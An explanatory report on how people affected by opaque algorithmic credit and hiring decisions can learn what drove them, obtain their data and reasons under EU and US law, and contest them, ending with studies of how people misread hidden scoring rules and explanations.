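# Finding out what drives an opaque AI decision, and contesting it

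## Opaque decisions, recourse and contestation

A decision system is opaque when the people it affects cannot tell how it decides, because its rule is secret, too complex to follow, or both. Lenders use such systems to grant or refuse credit, employers to sort job applications, and courts to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Some are formulas short enough to work out on paper, and others are machine-learning models fitted to large sets of past cases. The *decision subject* is the person the system helps to decide about. After a refusal, she may want to know what to change before she applies again, or she may think the refusal was a mistake and want it reversed. Researchers use *recourse* to mean a change that would bring a better decision next time, and *contestation* to mean a challenge to the decision already made.

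### From features to a decision

A lender wants to know whether an applicant will repay, which nobody can observe in advance. It works instead from *features*, recorded facts such as income or missed payments, which went together with repayment or default among earlier borrowers. A model turns the features into an estimated probability of repayment, and the lender sets a threshold that the estimate has to pass. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, write the rule like this:

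approve if p̂(x̃) > τ, otherwise refuse

Here x̃ is the applicant's features as recorded by the lender, p̂ is the model's estimate, and τ is the threshold. The record may be inaccurate, and the estimate may differ from the true probability for people with those features. Even if the estimate is exactly right, the lender can be wrong about an individual, since some people with a 90% chance of repaying will default. The lender's choice of τ determines how much of that error it accepts and in which direction. Freiesleben and colleagues regard this as an ethical choice that no amount of data can determine.

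The Federal Reserve's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring* (2007) illustrates how a credit score is built. Federal Reserve staff built their own model from the credit records of 301,536 anonymous people, taken in June 2003 and December 2004 so that they could see who had fallen behind on payments in between. They used 19 of the 312 credit characteristics in the data. US law bars race and sex from such models and restricts the use of age, but the staff found that one permitted characteristic, the length of a person's credit history, partly stood in for age. It also predicted default in its own right, so dropping it would have made the model less accurate. Someone who read the full list of 19 characteristics could not have learned this from the list alone.

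A hypothetical lender uses a much simpler scoring formula. It adds 2 points for every $1,000 of annual income, subtracts 3 for every percentage point of income that goes to debt payments, and adds 10 for every year in the current job. The lender approves applicants who score at least 40. One applicant earns $40,000 a year, pays $12,000 a year on debts and has been in the job for 2 years.

| Feature | Value on file | Weight | Points |
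|---|---|---|---|
| Income | $40,000 | +2 per $1,000 | 80 |
| Debt payments | 30% of income | −3 per percentage point | −90 |
| Time in current job | 2 years | +10 per year | 20 |
| Total | | | 10 |

The lender refuses the loan because the applicant's score is 30 points below the cutoff of 40. Scores of this sort rank applicants and are not probabilities. The lender chose 40 because an acceptable share of its past borrowers with that score repaid their loans.

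The applicant sees only a refusal. She does not see that there were three features, how much weight each carried, where the cut-off lay, or what figures the lender had on file for her. She cannot tell whether she was close to the cut-off or far from it, because a total of 39 would have produced the same letter.

A lender using a *general-purpose model*, usually a large language model built for many tasks, can write instructions in ordinary language instead of fitting weights to past loans. It might tell the model to judge whether the applicant can afford the loan and to answer with a number from 0 to 100, then give it the application form, the bank statements and perhaps a covering letter. The applicant cannot read the instructions. There is also no fixed list of features, so the employer's name or the phrasing of the letter could affect the result, as the income could. *Algorithmic Opacity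 as a Principal-Agent Problem* (Cofone and Strandburg, 2026) counts language models that produce assessments as text among algorithmic decision systems, alongside the older scoring models. The three-line loan score returns 10 every time it is given the same file, but a system that uses a language model may not be as consistent. For *Humanless Resources?*, published in July 2026, the campaign group Privacy International sent identical CVs to identical job listings on two recruitment platforms and got differing scores on both. On one of them, Talenteria, the gap was wide enough to make the difference between an interview and a rejection. Talenteria uses ChatGPT for initial screening, though the investigators could not establish how much of the scoring relied on it.

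### Three sources of opacity

An applicant may not know what drove a decision because the decision maker keeps the rule secret, because the rule is too complex to follow, or because she never learns that an AI system was involved. Publishing the rule ends the secrecy but may do little to make it easier to follow. Neither publishing nor simplifying the rule helps people who don't know that a system was involved.

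*Deep opacity and AI* (2025) calls opacity "shallow" when it rests on power structures. The loan example fits this label because the lender chooses to keep its formula secret and could print it on the back of the refusal letter. Decision makers usually defend secrecy by saying that people would game a published rule, or that the rule is a trade secret. Cofone and Strandburg report that New York City's school officials give both reasons for not disclosing how their admissions lottery combines priority rules with random numbers.

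Cofone and Strandburg find that the gaming defence of secrecy holds only under four conditions. The features must be loose proxies for what the decision maker cares about; people must be able to change them; the change must be worth the effort and expense; and it must raise the score without making the person more deserving of approval. An applicant who learns how much debt counts and pays hers down does not meet the last condition, because she has become a better risk. One who borrows from a relative to clear a credit card balance for the week of the application would meet all four. Each feature therefore has to be tested separately, and a lender whose score relied on easily staged facts could have a fair case for keeping those facts secret.

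Cofone and Strandburg are more critical of the case for trade secrecy. Its relevant purpose is to let innovators recover their investment before competitors copy them. That purpose doesn't apply when a public agency designs its own system, and it applies only weakly when an agency pays a contractor for a bespoke one, since the price already covers the development. It still applies to some extent to products sold off the shelf. Cofone and Strandburg accept that disclosure can do real harm, but they argue that the decision maker should not be the one to weigh that harm, because secrecy also hides poor design and bias, which gives the decision maker an incentive to prefer it. They think error rates and the spread of outcomes across groups can be published without endangering either interest. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026) lists intentional opacity among the ways organisations resist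 challenges to their systems, along with limits on who may complain, when and where.

Publishing a complex model would not make it easy to understand. In a 2016 account summarised in *Data over dialogue* (2025), the sociologist Jenna Burrell attributed this difficulty to a mismatch between mathematical optimisation over very many dimensions and reasoning on a human scale. In the loan score, each percentage point of debt lowers the score by 3 points for every applicant. In a model with hundreds of interacting features, there may be no such figure, because the effect of debt depends on everything else in the file. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) also distinguishes the finished prediction function from the learning process that produced it, and both remain hard to understand. Burrell counted a lack of technical training as a separate source of opacity,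 so a rule that a statistician reads with ease may still be opaque to the applicant.

How far a model's complexity excuses a lack of disclosure is disputed. Cofone and Strandburg think this excuse is often overstated, since a developer can disclose a great deal about a model that nobody fully understands, including what it was trained to predict and on what data. People can also learn how a model responds to changed inputs without understanding how it works internally.

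The third source has become prominent in disputes over hiring. A suit filed on 20 January 2026 against Eightfold, a company that ranks job candidates for large employers, alleges that it compiled reports on applicants from social media and other online sources. The plaintiffs say they had no opportunity to correct inaccuracies, according to Bloomberg Government's *Eightfold AI Sued Over ‘Hidden’ Reports on Job Applicants* (2026). The software allegedly attached labels such as "team player" or "introvert" before any human read the application, according to Akin Gump's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026). Applicants who never learn that such a report exists cannot make these claims.

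In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal case in California over hiring software, not knowing whether AI was used has become a legal obstacle. More than 15,000 people have joined an age-discrimination claim that is open only to those whom Workday's AI features "scored, sorted, ranked, or screened". Each employer decides whether to switch the features on. In filings of 10 November 2026, described in Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argues that there is no evidence this happened to the overwhelming majority. It also says the plaintiffs report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had enabled a challenged feature and from nearly 500 that had not. The court has not ruled on either point, and a hearing is set for March 2027. If Workday's count is right, it weakens the claim that the software caused the rejections, but it also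 means that applicants cannot tell from the outcome whether software scored them.

### Recourse, contestation and justification

*Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification* (2018) defines recourse as a person's ability to get the result she wants from "a fixed model", so she has to change her own circumstances while the model stays the same. The refused applicant has recourse if she can reduce her debt payments from $12,000 to $8,000 a year, which is 20% of her income. Her score then becomes 80 − 60 + 20 = 40. Under the definition in *A survey of algorithmic recourse* (2020), a person has recourse only if she has both an explanation of why the lender refused and a recommendation for getting the loan in future.

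Now suppose she was paying $8,000 all along, and the lender's file still includes a car loan she cleared last year. Her true score was 40 on the day of the refusal. She has nothing to change, and advice on improving her score could lead her to look for a second job to offset a debt she no longer has. She needs to contest the decision. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, call a decision contestable when the decision subject receives information that gives her grounds to demand the decision's revocation. They use "revocation" broadly to cover a review, a correction or a fresh run of the procedure.

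Someone seeking recourse accepts that the lender judged her correctly and wants to change both her situation and the decision, while someone contesting the decision argues that she would have repaid and that only the decision has to change. Huang and Grote describe recourse as forward-looking and cooperative, and contestation as backward-looking and adversarial, since an institution may lose trust or face liability if an error comes to light. The institution may then have a motive to choose explanations that conceal the error.

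The same explanation can occasionally serve both recourse and contestation. "With debt payments at 20% of income you would have been approved" is a *counterfactual explanation*, a statement of how the inputs would have had to differ for the decision to differ. It tells an applicant whose payments really are 30% what to change, and it gives an applicant who knows that hers are 20% evidence of a mistake. Huang and Grote warn against relying on one explanation for both purposes. Recourse needs features that people can change, whereas many strong grounds for a challenge involve race, sex or age, which they cannot easily change. If a rejected job applicant is told that she would have got an interview had she been three years younger, the information is useless as advice but may be very useful for challenging the rejection.

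How much evidence a challenger needs depends on whether she wants a decision reviewed or reversed. Huang and Grote distinguish a *triggering* standard, which requires evidence of a serious enough possibility of error to start a review, from an *overturn* standard, which requires enough evidence to reverse the decision. They adopt the triggering standard. Freiesleben and colleagues look for evidence that should make the decision maker reverse the decision by its own principles, which is much more demanding. This difference in standards explains part of the disagreement over whether explanations help people contest decisions. Huang and Grote also assume, for simplicity, that the decision is fully automated. When an official makes the final decision, a challenger also has to find out how the official used the score, because a person can correct a bad recommendation or misuse a good one.

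*Justification*, in Huang and Grote's scheme, concerns the use of a model across everyone it might be applied to. A lender justifies its credit score by showing that it predicts repayment reliably and treats people fairly. Developers and the institutions that use the models are responsible for this work, which requires statistical expertise. In contestation, the decision subject has to find the error in her own case. Justifying a model does not rule out such errors, since a score that ranks thousands of borrowers well can still rest on a wrong figure in one file. Similarly, a score that is unfair to a group may not have harmed every member of it.

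Huang and Grote note that Alfrink and colleagues define contestability more broadly, to include protection against illegitimate and unjust systems. *Two Means to an End Goal* (2025), an interview study on AI in the public sector, concludes that describing how a system reached a decision does not justify it, and that people need the justification to contest effectively. Huang and Grote separate challenges to a decision from challenges to the policy behind it because they call for different information, which helps someone deciding which documents to request. But under their narrower definition, an applicant whose file is accurate cannot challenge her own refusal on the grounds that 3 points is an absurd penalty for each percentage point of debt, because that is a complaint about the lender's policy. One participant in the interview study suggested using class actions to contest patterns of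 decisions, a route the study's interviewees thought was insufficiently explored under current EU law.

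## How to find out that a system was used and obtain its data and reasons

A refused applicant usually has only a short letter to start from. To do anything about the refusal, she needs to know whether a system took part in the decision, what data about her it used, and why she was refused. No EU or US law provides all of this in every case. EU rights depend largely on how far the decision is automated, while US rights depend on the kind of decision and on which company supplied the data.

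### Learning that a system took part

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, lets anyone ask an organisation whether it holds personal data about them. Under Article 15, the organisation must also disclose whether it makes automated decisions covered by Article 22. These are decisions based "solely" on automated processing that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. The request is normally free, and the organisation normally has a month to answer.

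The word "solely" lets a lender argue that its staff make the decisions. The Court of Justice of the European Union limited this argument in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German agency that calculates credit scores for lenders. The court ruled that calculating a score is itself an automated decision when the lender draws strongly on it, a reading that Freiesleben and colleagues describe as broad. A refused borrower therefore has reason to write to both the agency and the bank. But if a loan officer gave real weight to other evidence, both can reply that Article 22 does not apply.

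The EU's AI Act of 2024 has a broader notice duty. Organisations must tell people when they use certain high-risk systems to make, or help make, decisions about them. The Act lists credit scoring and recruitment among its high-risk uses.

In the United States, no general federal law requires lenders or employers to disclose that they used software in making a decision. Some state and local laws do, and new rules in Colorado and California take effect on 1 January 2027. Colorado's SB 26-189, signed on 14 May 2026, replaces the state's 2024 AI Act. It covers automated technology that "materially influences" a consequential decision, so a decision should not fall outside the law just because an employee signed off on it. A lawsuit by xAI could still delay the Colorado law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

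The Colorado General Assembly's summary, *Automated Decision-Making Technology*, says that Colorado businesses will have to give notice at the point where a consumer interacts with the system. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor reports that a prominent public notice, such as one on an online application portal, can be enough, and many applicants may click past it. A consumer cannot sue over a missing notice. According to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*, only the Attorney General can enforce the act, and a business first gets 60 days to fix a violation if it can be fixed, unless the violation was knowing or repeated.

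The California Privacy Protection Agency issued the state's rules and confirmed their 2027 starting date in *California Finalizes Regulations to Strengthen Consumers' Privacy* (2025). Businesses that use automated technology to make significant decisions must give notice beforehand, offer an opt-out in most cases, and provide information about the use on request (Mayer Brown, 2026). The notice must explain which categories of personal information affect the output and how the business uses that output, according to Bass, Berry & Sims' *Navigating the CPPA's New Regulations on Automated Decision-Making*. Manatt's *California Finalizes Rules on Automated Decisionmaking, Risk Assessments & Cybersecurity Audits* describes a large exception: the rules do not apply if a person who understands the output weighs it with other information and has authority to change the decision. An employer could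 therefore fall outside California's rules if a recruiter reads each application alongside its score, though Colorado's might still apply.

New York City has required notices about hiring software since July 2023. *Null Compliance* (2024), by Lucas Wright and colleagues, reports that 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found bias audits from 18 and notices to applicants from 13. The other employers did not necessarily break the law, because the city gives employers wide discretion to judge whether their software is covered. An applicant who sees no notice therefore cannot tell whether the employer uses no such software, considers it exempt or has ignored the rule. Colorado's "materially influences" test and California's exception for human review also leave the first judgement to the business.

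### Obtaining the data

Article 15 of the GDPR entitles a person to a copy of her data even if a human made the decision, and Article 16 lets her have mistakes corrected. These rights may be the most useful ones for the applicant whose file still includes a car loan she has paid off, because she can recognise that mistake without understanding the scoring formula.

Freiesleben and colleagues think EU law supports giving people more than a copy of their file. Under Recital 71, part of the GDPR's preamble, organisations should correct factors that make personal data inaccurate and minimise the risk of errors. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the most direct way to do this is to give people access to the data the system holds on them. They read Article 22's right to "express" a point of view as support for letting people submit facts the model left out. They also think the right to an explanation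 may cover *what-if queries*, in which a person runs the system on altered inputs to see the result.

A preamble guides the interpretation of a law but creates no rights by itself, and Freiesleben and colleagues say only that people "arguably" have these rights. They accept that what-if queries might expose proprietary information and that reviewing everyone's additional evidence could be expensive. They reply that people can't use a right to contest without such information, and that an organisation unable to provide it should perhaps not automate the decision.

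The United States has no general right of this kind. The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) of 1970 instead regulates *consumer reporting agencies*, companies such as credit bureaus that assemble or evaluate information about people and supply it to others. A lender that refuses an applicant partly because of an agency's report must name the agency. The applicant then has 60 days to request a free copy of her file, and can dispute its contents. The agency generally has 30 days to investigate, and must correct or delete anything it finds wrong or cannot verify.

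In a study the Federal Trade Commission published in 2012, 1,001 consumers checked their credit reports with a researcher's help. About 26% identified at least one potentially important error, and 21% had a report changed after disputing it. These figures suggest that checking a credit report is worth the effort. They do not show how many people check theirs after a refusal, or how many errors they would find without help.

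The FCRA does not cover everything in the lender's file. The applicant's income and time in her job came from her own application form, so if an employee typed them in wrongly, the credit bureau's file would not show the mistake. The Act also exempts risk scores from an ordinary file request, but a lender that relied on a credit score must disclose it when refusing the loan.

Job applicants have stronger protection than borrowers in one respect. An employer that plans to reject an applicant because of a consumer report must first send her a copy, then wait a reasonable time before sending the final notice, so that she can point out a mistake while the decision is still open (Fisher Phillips, *Job Applicants Sue AI Screening Company for FCRA Violations*, 2026).

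### Whether a job applicant's score is a consumer report

Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik, the plaintiffs in the Eightfold suit, want these rights to apply to Eightfold's scores. Their complaint, *Kistler et al. v. Eightfold AI Inc*, relies on the FCRA and on California's investigative consumer reporting and unfair competition laws. According to TechTarget's *The legal mistake courts should avoid in Eightfold AI lawsuit* (2026), Eightfold's platform combines CVs with public professional information, employers' data and proprietary data sets. It then gives each applicant a "match score" for the job, and employers may never look at the lowest-scoring applicants. The plaintiffs contend that a company doing this is a consumer reporting agency and that its scores are consumer reports.

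The content of the score affects how strong that claim is. *When AI Meets the FCRA* (Fox Rothschild, 2026) says software that only organises facts such as job titles and employment dates is less likely to produce a consumer report than software that generates inferences about a person. It describes Eightfold's scoring as including evaluations of "hireability" and of how similar an applicant is to high-performing employees.

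Eightfold disputes that it is a reporting agency. It asked the court to dismiss the case in April 2026, arguing that the FCRA does not cover software that analyses information applicants provide for an employer's internal use, according to MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026). But the complaint alleges that Eightfold also collected data from social media. Courts normally assume that a complaint's factual allegations are true when they consider a motion to dismiss, so Eightfold's description of its data may carry more weight later in the case.

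The plaintiffs lost some official support in May 2025, when the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau rescinded a 2024 circular that favoured applying the FCRA when employers use information from third parties, according to FindLaw. The case began in a California state court, but Akin Gump now lists a federal docket number for it. TechTarget's commentary still treated the main question as undecided in June 2026.

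If the plaintiffs win, applicants will be able to see their reports and dispute them. This would help most with factual errors, such as a job held by someone else with the same name. A label like "introvert" would be harder to dispute, because there may be no record for an agency to check it against.

California has created a separate right for current employees. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 947 on 30 September 2026, after vetoing an earlier version in 2025, according to the California Federation of Labor Unions (2026), which co-sponsored the bill. From 1 July 2027, an employer that relies primarily on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone must tell her so in writing. According to CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026), the notice must also confirm that a human reviewed and corroborated the decision, name someone she can contact,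 and explain her right to a description of the data about her that the system used. These required contents do not include the reasons for the decision.

Legislators weakened the right to data before passing the bill. CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) reproduces earlier drafts that would have given workers a copy of their most recent 12 months of data, and one that would have let them sue for damages. The final law gives workers only a description of the data. An employee might learn that the system used customer ratings but have no way to notice that some of those ratings were for a colleague.

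### Obtaining the reasons

In the leading EU ruling on reasons for automated decisions, case C-203/22 of 27 February 2025, the Court of Justice decided what the GDPR means by "meaningful information about the logic involved". The company has to explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data to reach its result. The case arose after a mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, and she asked that company how it had assessed her.

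The court ruled that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because neither would be concise and intelligible. It suggested that a company could tell her how far different data would have led to a different result, which amounts to a counterfactual explanation. The court presented this as one acceptable form of explanation, so she cannot insist on it.

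*Two Means to an End Goal* notes that the EU's rules do not specify whether an explanation should cover the individual decision or the system as a whole. The ruling also partly settles this question. A general brochure about credit scoring would not meet the court's standard because it would not describe how the company used this customer's data.

The court also held that a company that wants to withhold information as a trade secret must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the applicant may see. Member states cannot automatically exclude access whenever it would endanger a trade secret. Leaving the weighing to an authority or court fits Cofone and Strandburg's view that decision makers should not weigh the harm of disclosure themselves. The applicant may still need to file a complaint and wait for the outcome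 before anyone independent sees the material.

Article 86 of the AI Act could help people who fall outside Article 22 because a human made the final decision. It lets them ask the organisation that used a high-risk system to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision, where other EU law does not already give them that right. Article 86 was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the chapter on high-risk systems, to as late as December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring. Article 86 is in a different chapter but depends on the high-risk list, so anyone relying on it should first check the Act's current wording.

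US credit law is older and in some ways more practical. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to give reasons for a refusal whether a person or a computer made the decision, so the applicant doesn't have to find out which it was. Under the Act's Regulation B, a lender has 30 days from receiving a complete application to notify her of its decision. If it refuses, it must either state its principal reasons or tell her that she can request them within 60 days. It cannot simply say that she missed the qualifying score or did not meet its internal standards. In November 2025, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed amending Regulation B, mainly on discrimination, but not this notice rule.

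Lenders usually comply by giving *reason codes*, short standard phrases such as "length of employment" or "excessive obligations in relation to income", both from the regulation's sample form. According to the official commentary on Regulation B, giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant. A lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant.

The commentary lets a lender select the reasons by comparing the applicant's points on each feature with the average for either people who scored at or just above the cut-off or all applicants. The reasons are the features on which she falls furthest below that average. The table applies both methods to the loan score from the previous section, using invented averages.

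| Feature | Her points | Average near the cut-off | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 80 | 90 | 10 | 110 | 30 |
| Debt payments | −90 | −75 | 15 | −81 | 9 |
| Time in current job | 20 | 27 | 7 | 25 | 5 |
| Total | 10 | 42 | 32 | 54 | 44 |

She falls furthest behind on debt when compared with people near the cut-off, and on income when compared with all applicants. A lender that gave only its main reason could therefore lawfully cite either one for the same score, but only a letter citing debt would prompt her to look for the old car loan. If the lender listed all three features, she would not learn which mattered most. She could not learn from any version of the letter how much she had to change, or whether that change would be enough.

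Both methods assume that each feature contributes a number of points. A general-purpose model that reads a bank statement and returns a rating from 0 to 100 produces no points to compare. The lender still owes the applicant specific and accurate reasons. To find them, the lender would have to test how the rating responds to different inputs, or ask the model for an explanation and risk sending one that does not match what drove the rating.

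Colorado's new law will require another notice within 30 days of a refusal. According to ZwillGen, the notice must describe the decision and the technology's role in plain language and tell the consumer how to request more information. On request, she can learn the system's name, version and developer, and the types and sources of personal data it used. The version could matter to an auditor, who would want to test the software that assessed her rather than a later release.

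The details in Colorado depend on regulations that the Attorney General must adopt by 1 January 2027. The draft of 11 August 2026 proposes standards for the contents of these notices and for what counts as "meaningful human review" (Byte Back, 2026). The Colorado Department of Law scheduled a public hearing for 26 October (*Notice of Proposed Rulemaking*, 2026). The act also makes special accommodations for creditors (Holland & Knight, 2026), so a refused borrower may receive something different from a rejected job applicant.

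### What the refused borrower would receive

The table shows what the applicant could obtain under each law if her file still lists the old car loan and so wrongly puts her debt payments at 30% of income.

| Law | What she could obtain | What she would still lack |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, if software alone decided | Her data, including the car loan and the 30% figure, and an explanation of how the lender used them | Probably the weights and the cut-off |
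| AI Act, Article 86, once it applies and if a loan officer used the score | The score's role and the main elements of the decision | Probably the weights and the cut-off |
| Equal Credit Opportunity Act | A phrase such as "excessive obligations in relation to income" | The 30% figure, her total, the weights and the cut-off |
| Fair Credit Reporting Act, if the lender used a credit report | The agency's name, a file that lists the car loan, and a way to dispute it | The lender's formula and the figures it took from her application form |
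| Colorado's act, from 2027, subject to the terms for creditors | A description of the decision and the system's role, details of the system on request, and access to her data to correct it | Probably the weights and the cut-off |
| California's privacy rules, from 2027 | Probably very little from a lender | Nearly everything that federal law does not provide |

California's rules offer her so little because the state's privacy act exempts personal information that lenders handle under the federal financial privacy law. Colorado's act covers various data sets that California exempts, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Publishes Draft ADMT Regulations* (2026).

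An American applicant would need two documents to find the mistake. The reason code would point to her debts, and the credit bureau's file would list a loan she has already repaid. Once she disputes the entry, the bureau has to correct it, but neither federal act obliges the lender to reopen her application. In the EU, if software alone made the decision, she could also ask for a human to intervene and contest the refusal under Article 22. The regulation does not specify what evidence she would need or how the lender must respond. The legal scholars Kaminski and Urban, quoted by Freiesleben and colleagues, call this right "barely articulated".

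## What people infer about a hidden scoring rule

A refused borrower is unlikely to learn the lender's weights or cut-off through the laws in the previous section. She may still have a theory about them, based on common sense, online advice or what happened to her friends. If the theory is wrong, she could spend months improving something that counts for little, or challenge a part of the decision that made no difference. Researchers have studied how accurate these theories are, and whether people do better once they can see the rule.

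### Guessing what an app rewards

Many Kenyans borrow through apps that score them on how they use their phones. For *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020) built an app that imitated these lending apps and recruited 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from lending, so the app paid people according to what it predicted about them. It recorded over 1,000 aspects of phone use, including calls, texts and battery use, and offered each participant a new challenge every week.

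In some weeks, participants received a small payment whatever they did. The researchers used these weeks to learn how each person normally behaved and to fit rules that predicted characteristics such as income. In other weeks, the app paid for one named behaviour, such as 12 Kenyan shillings for every incoming call. In the last stage, it offered up to 1,000 shillings, about $10, if it classed the participant as, for example, a high earner.

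The researchers decided at random who could see the rule. When the rule was hidden, participants saw only the characteristic and the reward. When it was disclosed, they also saw the formula in words and could move sliders to see what different behaviour would earn. Nobody faced a hidden rule after seeing a disclosed one for the same characteristic.

The table shows how behaviour changed when the app rewarded people for looking like high earners. The figures, with standard errors in brackets, come from a revised version of the paper, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight's *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (2025).

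| Behaviour | Reward per action (US cents) | Weekly change, rule hidden | Weekly change, rule shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls made | +0.625 | −4.7 (8.3) | +13.7 (12.9) |
| Texts sent | −0.395 | +12.5 (13.4) | −17.5 (11.0) |
| Texts received | +0.065 | +17.4 (22.1) | −6.5 (18.8) |
| Calls with people not in contacts | 0 | +0.8 (3.5) | +0.3 (3.3) |
| Average evening call, in seconds | 0 | −4.3 (4.7) | −2.1 (4.4) |

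People facing the hidden rule made fewer calls and sent more texts, the opposite of what the app rewarded. Those who could see the rule made more calls and sent fewer texts, as the app rewarded, but they also received fewer texts, which slightly reduced their reward. The 2020 version shows the same pattern. None of these changes is statistically significant, so the table alone cannot establish that people guessed wrongly.

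Across all the characteristics, 38.5% of the estimated changes under hidden rules went in the rewarded direction, fewer than the 50% expected if people had picked directions at random. Under disclosed rules, 75.4% did. The hidden rules also produced more statistically significant changes in the wrong direction (21.1%) than in the right one (14.0%). This suggests that many participants acted on a theory of the rule, often a mistaken one. They could change how they used their phones, and did so when the app paid for a single named behaviour.

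Even someone who knew many rich people would have struggled to guess the rule. Phone use explained less than 3% of the variation in participants' incomes, so the weights reflected weak correlations in one group of Nairobi residents. Each challenge also lasted only a week, and participants learned what they had earned after it ended. A borrower who assumes that debt counts against her is more likely to be right. The Kenyan results apply most directly to systems that use features with no obvious connection to the decision.

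### Learning from a changing score

Hatim Rahman's *The Invisible Cage* (2021) studied freelancers on an online labour platform, who had much longer to learn. Over more than three years, Rahman interviewed freelancers, collected documents and observed the site as a registered user. The platform had introduced an undisclosed rating algorithm to make their scores differ more meaningfully. The score affected freelancers' access to clients, so they had a strong reason to find out what raised it.

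Some freelancers experimented with ways to improve their scores, while others restricted their activity on the platform. Their choice depended on how successful they already were, how much they relied on the platform for work, and whether their score had fallen before.

Neither group could identify the criteria. The freelancers who experimented could not predict what would count or when that would change, so a higher score after a new tactic did not show that the tactic had worked. They could not submit two cases that differed in only one respect, as an auditor does. Freelancers who withdrew had less to lose from the algorithm, but they also saw fewer results to learn from. A loan applicant has even less evidence, since she gets a yes or no a few times in her life and never sees a running score.

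### Spending effort when the weights are known

People who are shown the weights no longer have to guess them, but they still have to decide how to act on them. Ebrahimi, Vaccaro and Naghizadeh (2024) studied this decision with 100 people in the United States in *The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification*. Each participant advised a relative on how to spend ten hours improving a college application that an AI system would assess. A bar chart showed the true weight of every feature the system used.

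Some participants had two features to improve, a résumé and a cover letter. Others also had an interview and a LinkedIn profile. The weights were either similar or very unequal. Each of the first four hours spent on a feature raised its score by 5 points, each of the next four by 2.5 points, and each hour after that by 1 point.

The next hour is best spent on the feature where the weight multiplied by the points gained is largest. A fifth hour on the interview earns only 2.5 points, but it is still worth more than a first hour on the résumé if the interview has more than twice the résumé's weight. With four unequal features, the best plan was to spend eight hours on the interview, divide the other two between the résumé and the cover letter, and ignore the LinkedIn profile.

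| Version of the task | Best plan | All ten hours on one feature | Other poor plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two features, similar weights | 21 | 0 | 6 |
| Four features, similar weights | 14 | 1 | 10 |
| Two features, unequal weights | 5 | 3 | 16 |
| Four features, unequal weights | 1 | 1 | 22 |

Only one of the 24 people given four unequal features found the best plan. On average, this group spent about four hours too little on the interview, and 18 of them put time into the LinkedIn profile. Ebrahimi and colleagues conclude that people underestimate the most important feature and overestimate the least important one.

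A simpler possible explanation is that participants ignored the chart and divided their hours evenly. That would have produced the same pattern of success and failure, because an even split was a best plan in both versions with similar weights and a poor one in both versions with unequal weights. Ebrahimi and colleagues acknowledge that some people may prefer to put some effort into every feature. The groups were also small. Participants had no application of their own at stake, so real applicants might take more care, but they would also face a harder problem because nobody tells a borrower how many points an hour of effort will add.

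### Reading too much into an explanation

An applicant is more likely to receive an explanation of her own result than a full list of weights. In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) examined what people conclude from three common kinds of explanation. They trained a neural network on credit data and presented its output as a score for someone requesting a higher credit card limit. A feature-importance chart showed how much each fact had raised or lowered that person's score. A set of curves showed how the score would change if one fact changed and the others stayed the same. A counterfactual explanation gave the smallest changes that would improve the score.

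In long interviews, nine people without training in machine learning usually understood what each explanation showed, but they rarely noticed when they could not use it to answer a question. Seven of the nine assumed that the facts listed in the counterfactual explanation mattered most to the original result. All nine judged importance from the shape of the curves, which show the effect of possible changes, not how much each fact contributed to the current score.

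Four people used the feature-importance chart to decide whether a feature's value should increase or decrease. One reasoned that features with negative contributions must have low values that needed to increase. An applicant who applied that reasoning to the loan score in this report's first section, where debt payments contributed −90 points, would conclude that they should borrow more. People could make a similar mistake with a reason code, which only names a factor.

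Giving the interviewees all three explanations together did not reliably correct these mistakes. Some picked a favourite and treated any apparent agreement with the others as confirmation. Xuan and colleagues then tried a chatbot that answered each question with a suitable explanation. People received the right information but often kept their misreading of the first explanation, without learning why it was wrong.

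The researchers therefore built a chatbot that first tells people when an explanation cannot support their conclusion, then supplies one that can. A language model interprets the question, and separate software calculates the explanation. They tested the chatbot online with 316 people, each of whom saw either feature-importance charts or curves. One group saw only the explanation and a short note on its meaning, another used a chatbot that pointed out the explanation's limits, and a third used the full version.

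Everyone then answered ten questions about two new applicants without the chatbot's help. Four questions had answers in the explanation. For the other six, the correct response was "cannot tell from this explanation".

| Help received beforehand | Correct answers, feature-importance charts | Correct answers, curves |
|---|---|---|
| Short note only | 49.3% | 40.1% |
| Chatbot that pointed out limits | 61.5% | 49.2% |
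| Chatbot that also supplied a suitable explanation | 76.0% | 72.0% |

People who had only the feature-importance charts and the note answered 67.6% of the answerable questions correctly and, calculating from their overall score, about 37% of the unanswerable ones. People who had used the full chatbot with these charts got 80.4% of the answerable questions right and, by the same calculation, about 73% of the unanswerable ones. Because they did better on both kinds of question, they had not simply learned to choose "cannot tell" more often.

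Part of the improvement may come from practice. The chatbot groups had to ask at least five questions about each of two sample applicants, and they spent about 16 minutes on the study, compared with 10 for the others. Even so, the low scores in the group with only a note suggest that refused applicants may learn little from a chart that a lender mails them.

### The case for keeping rules secret

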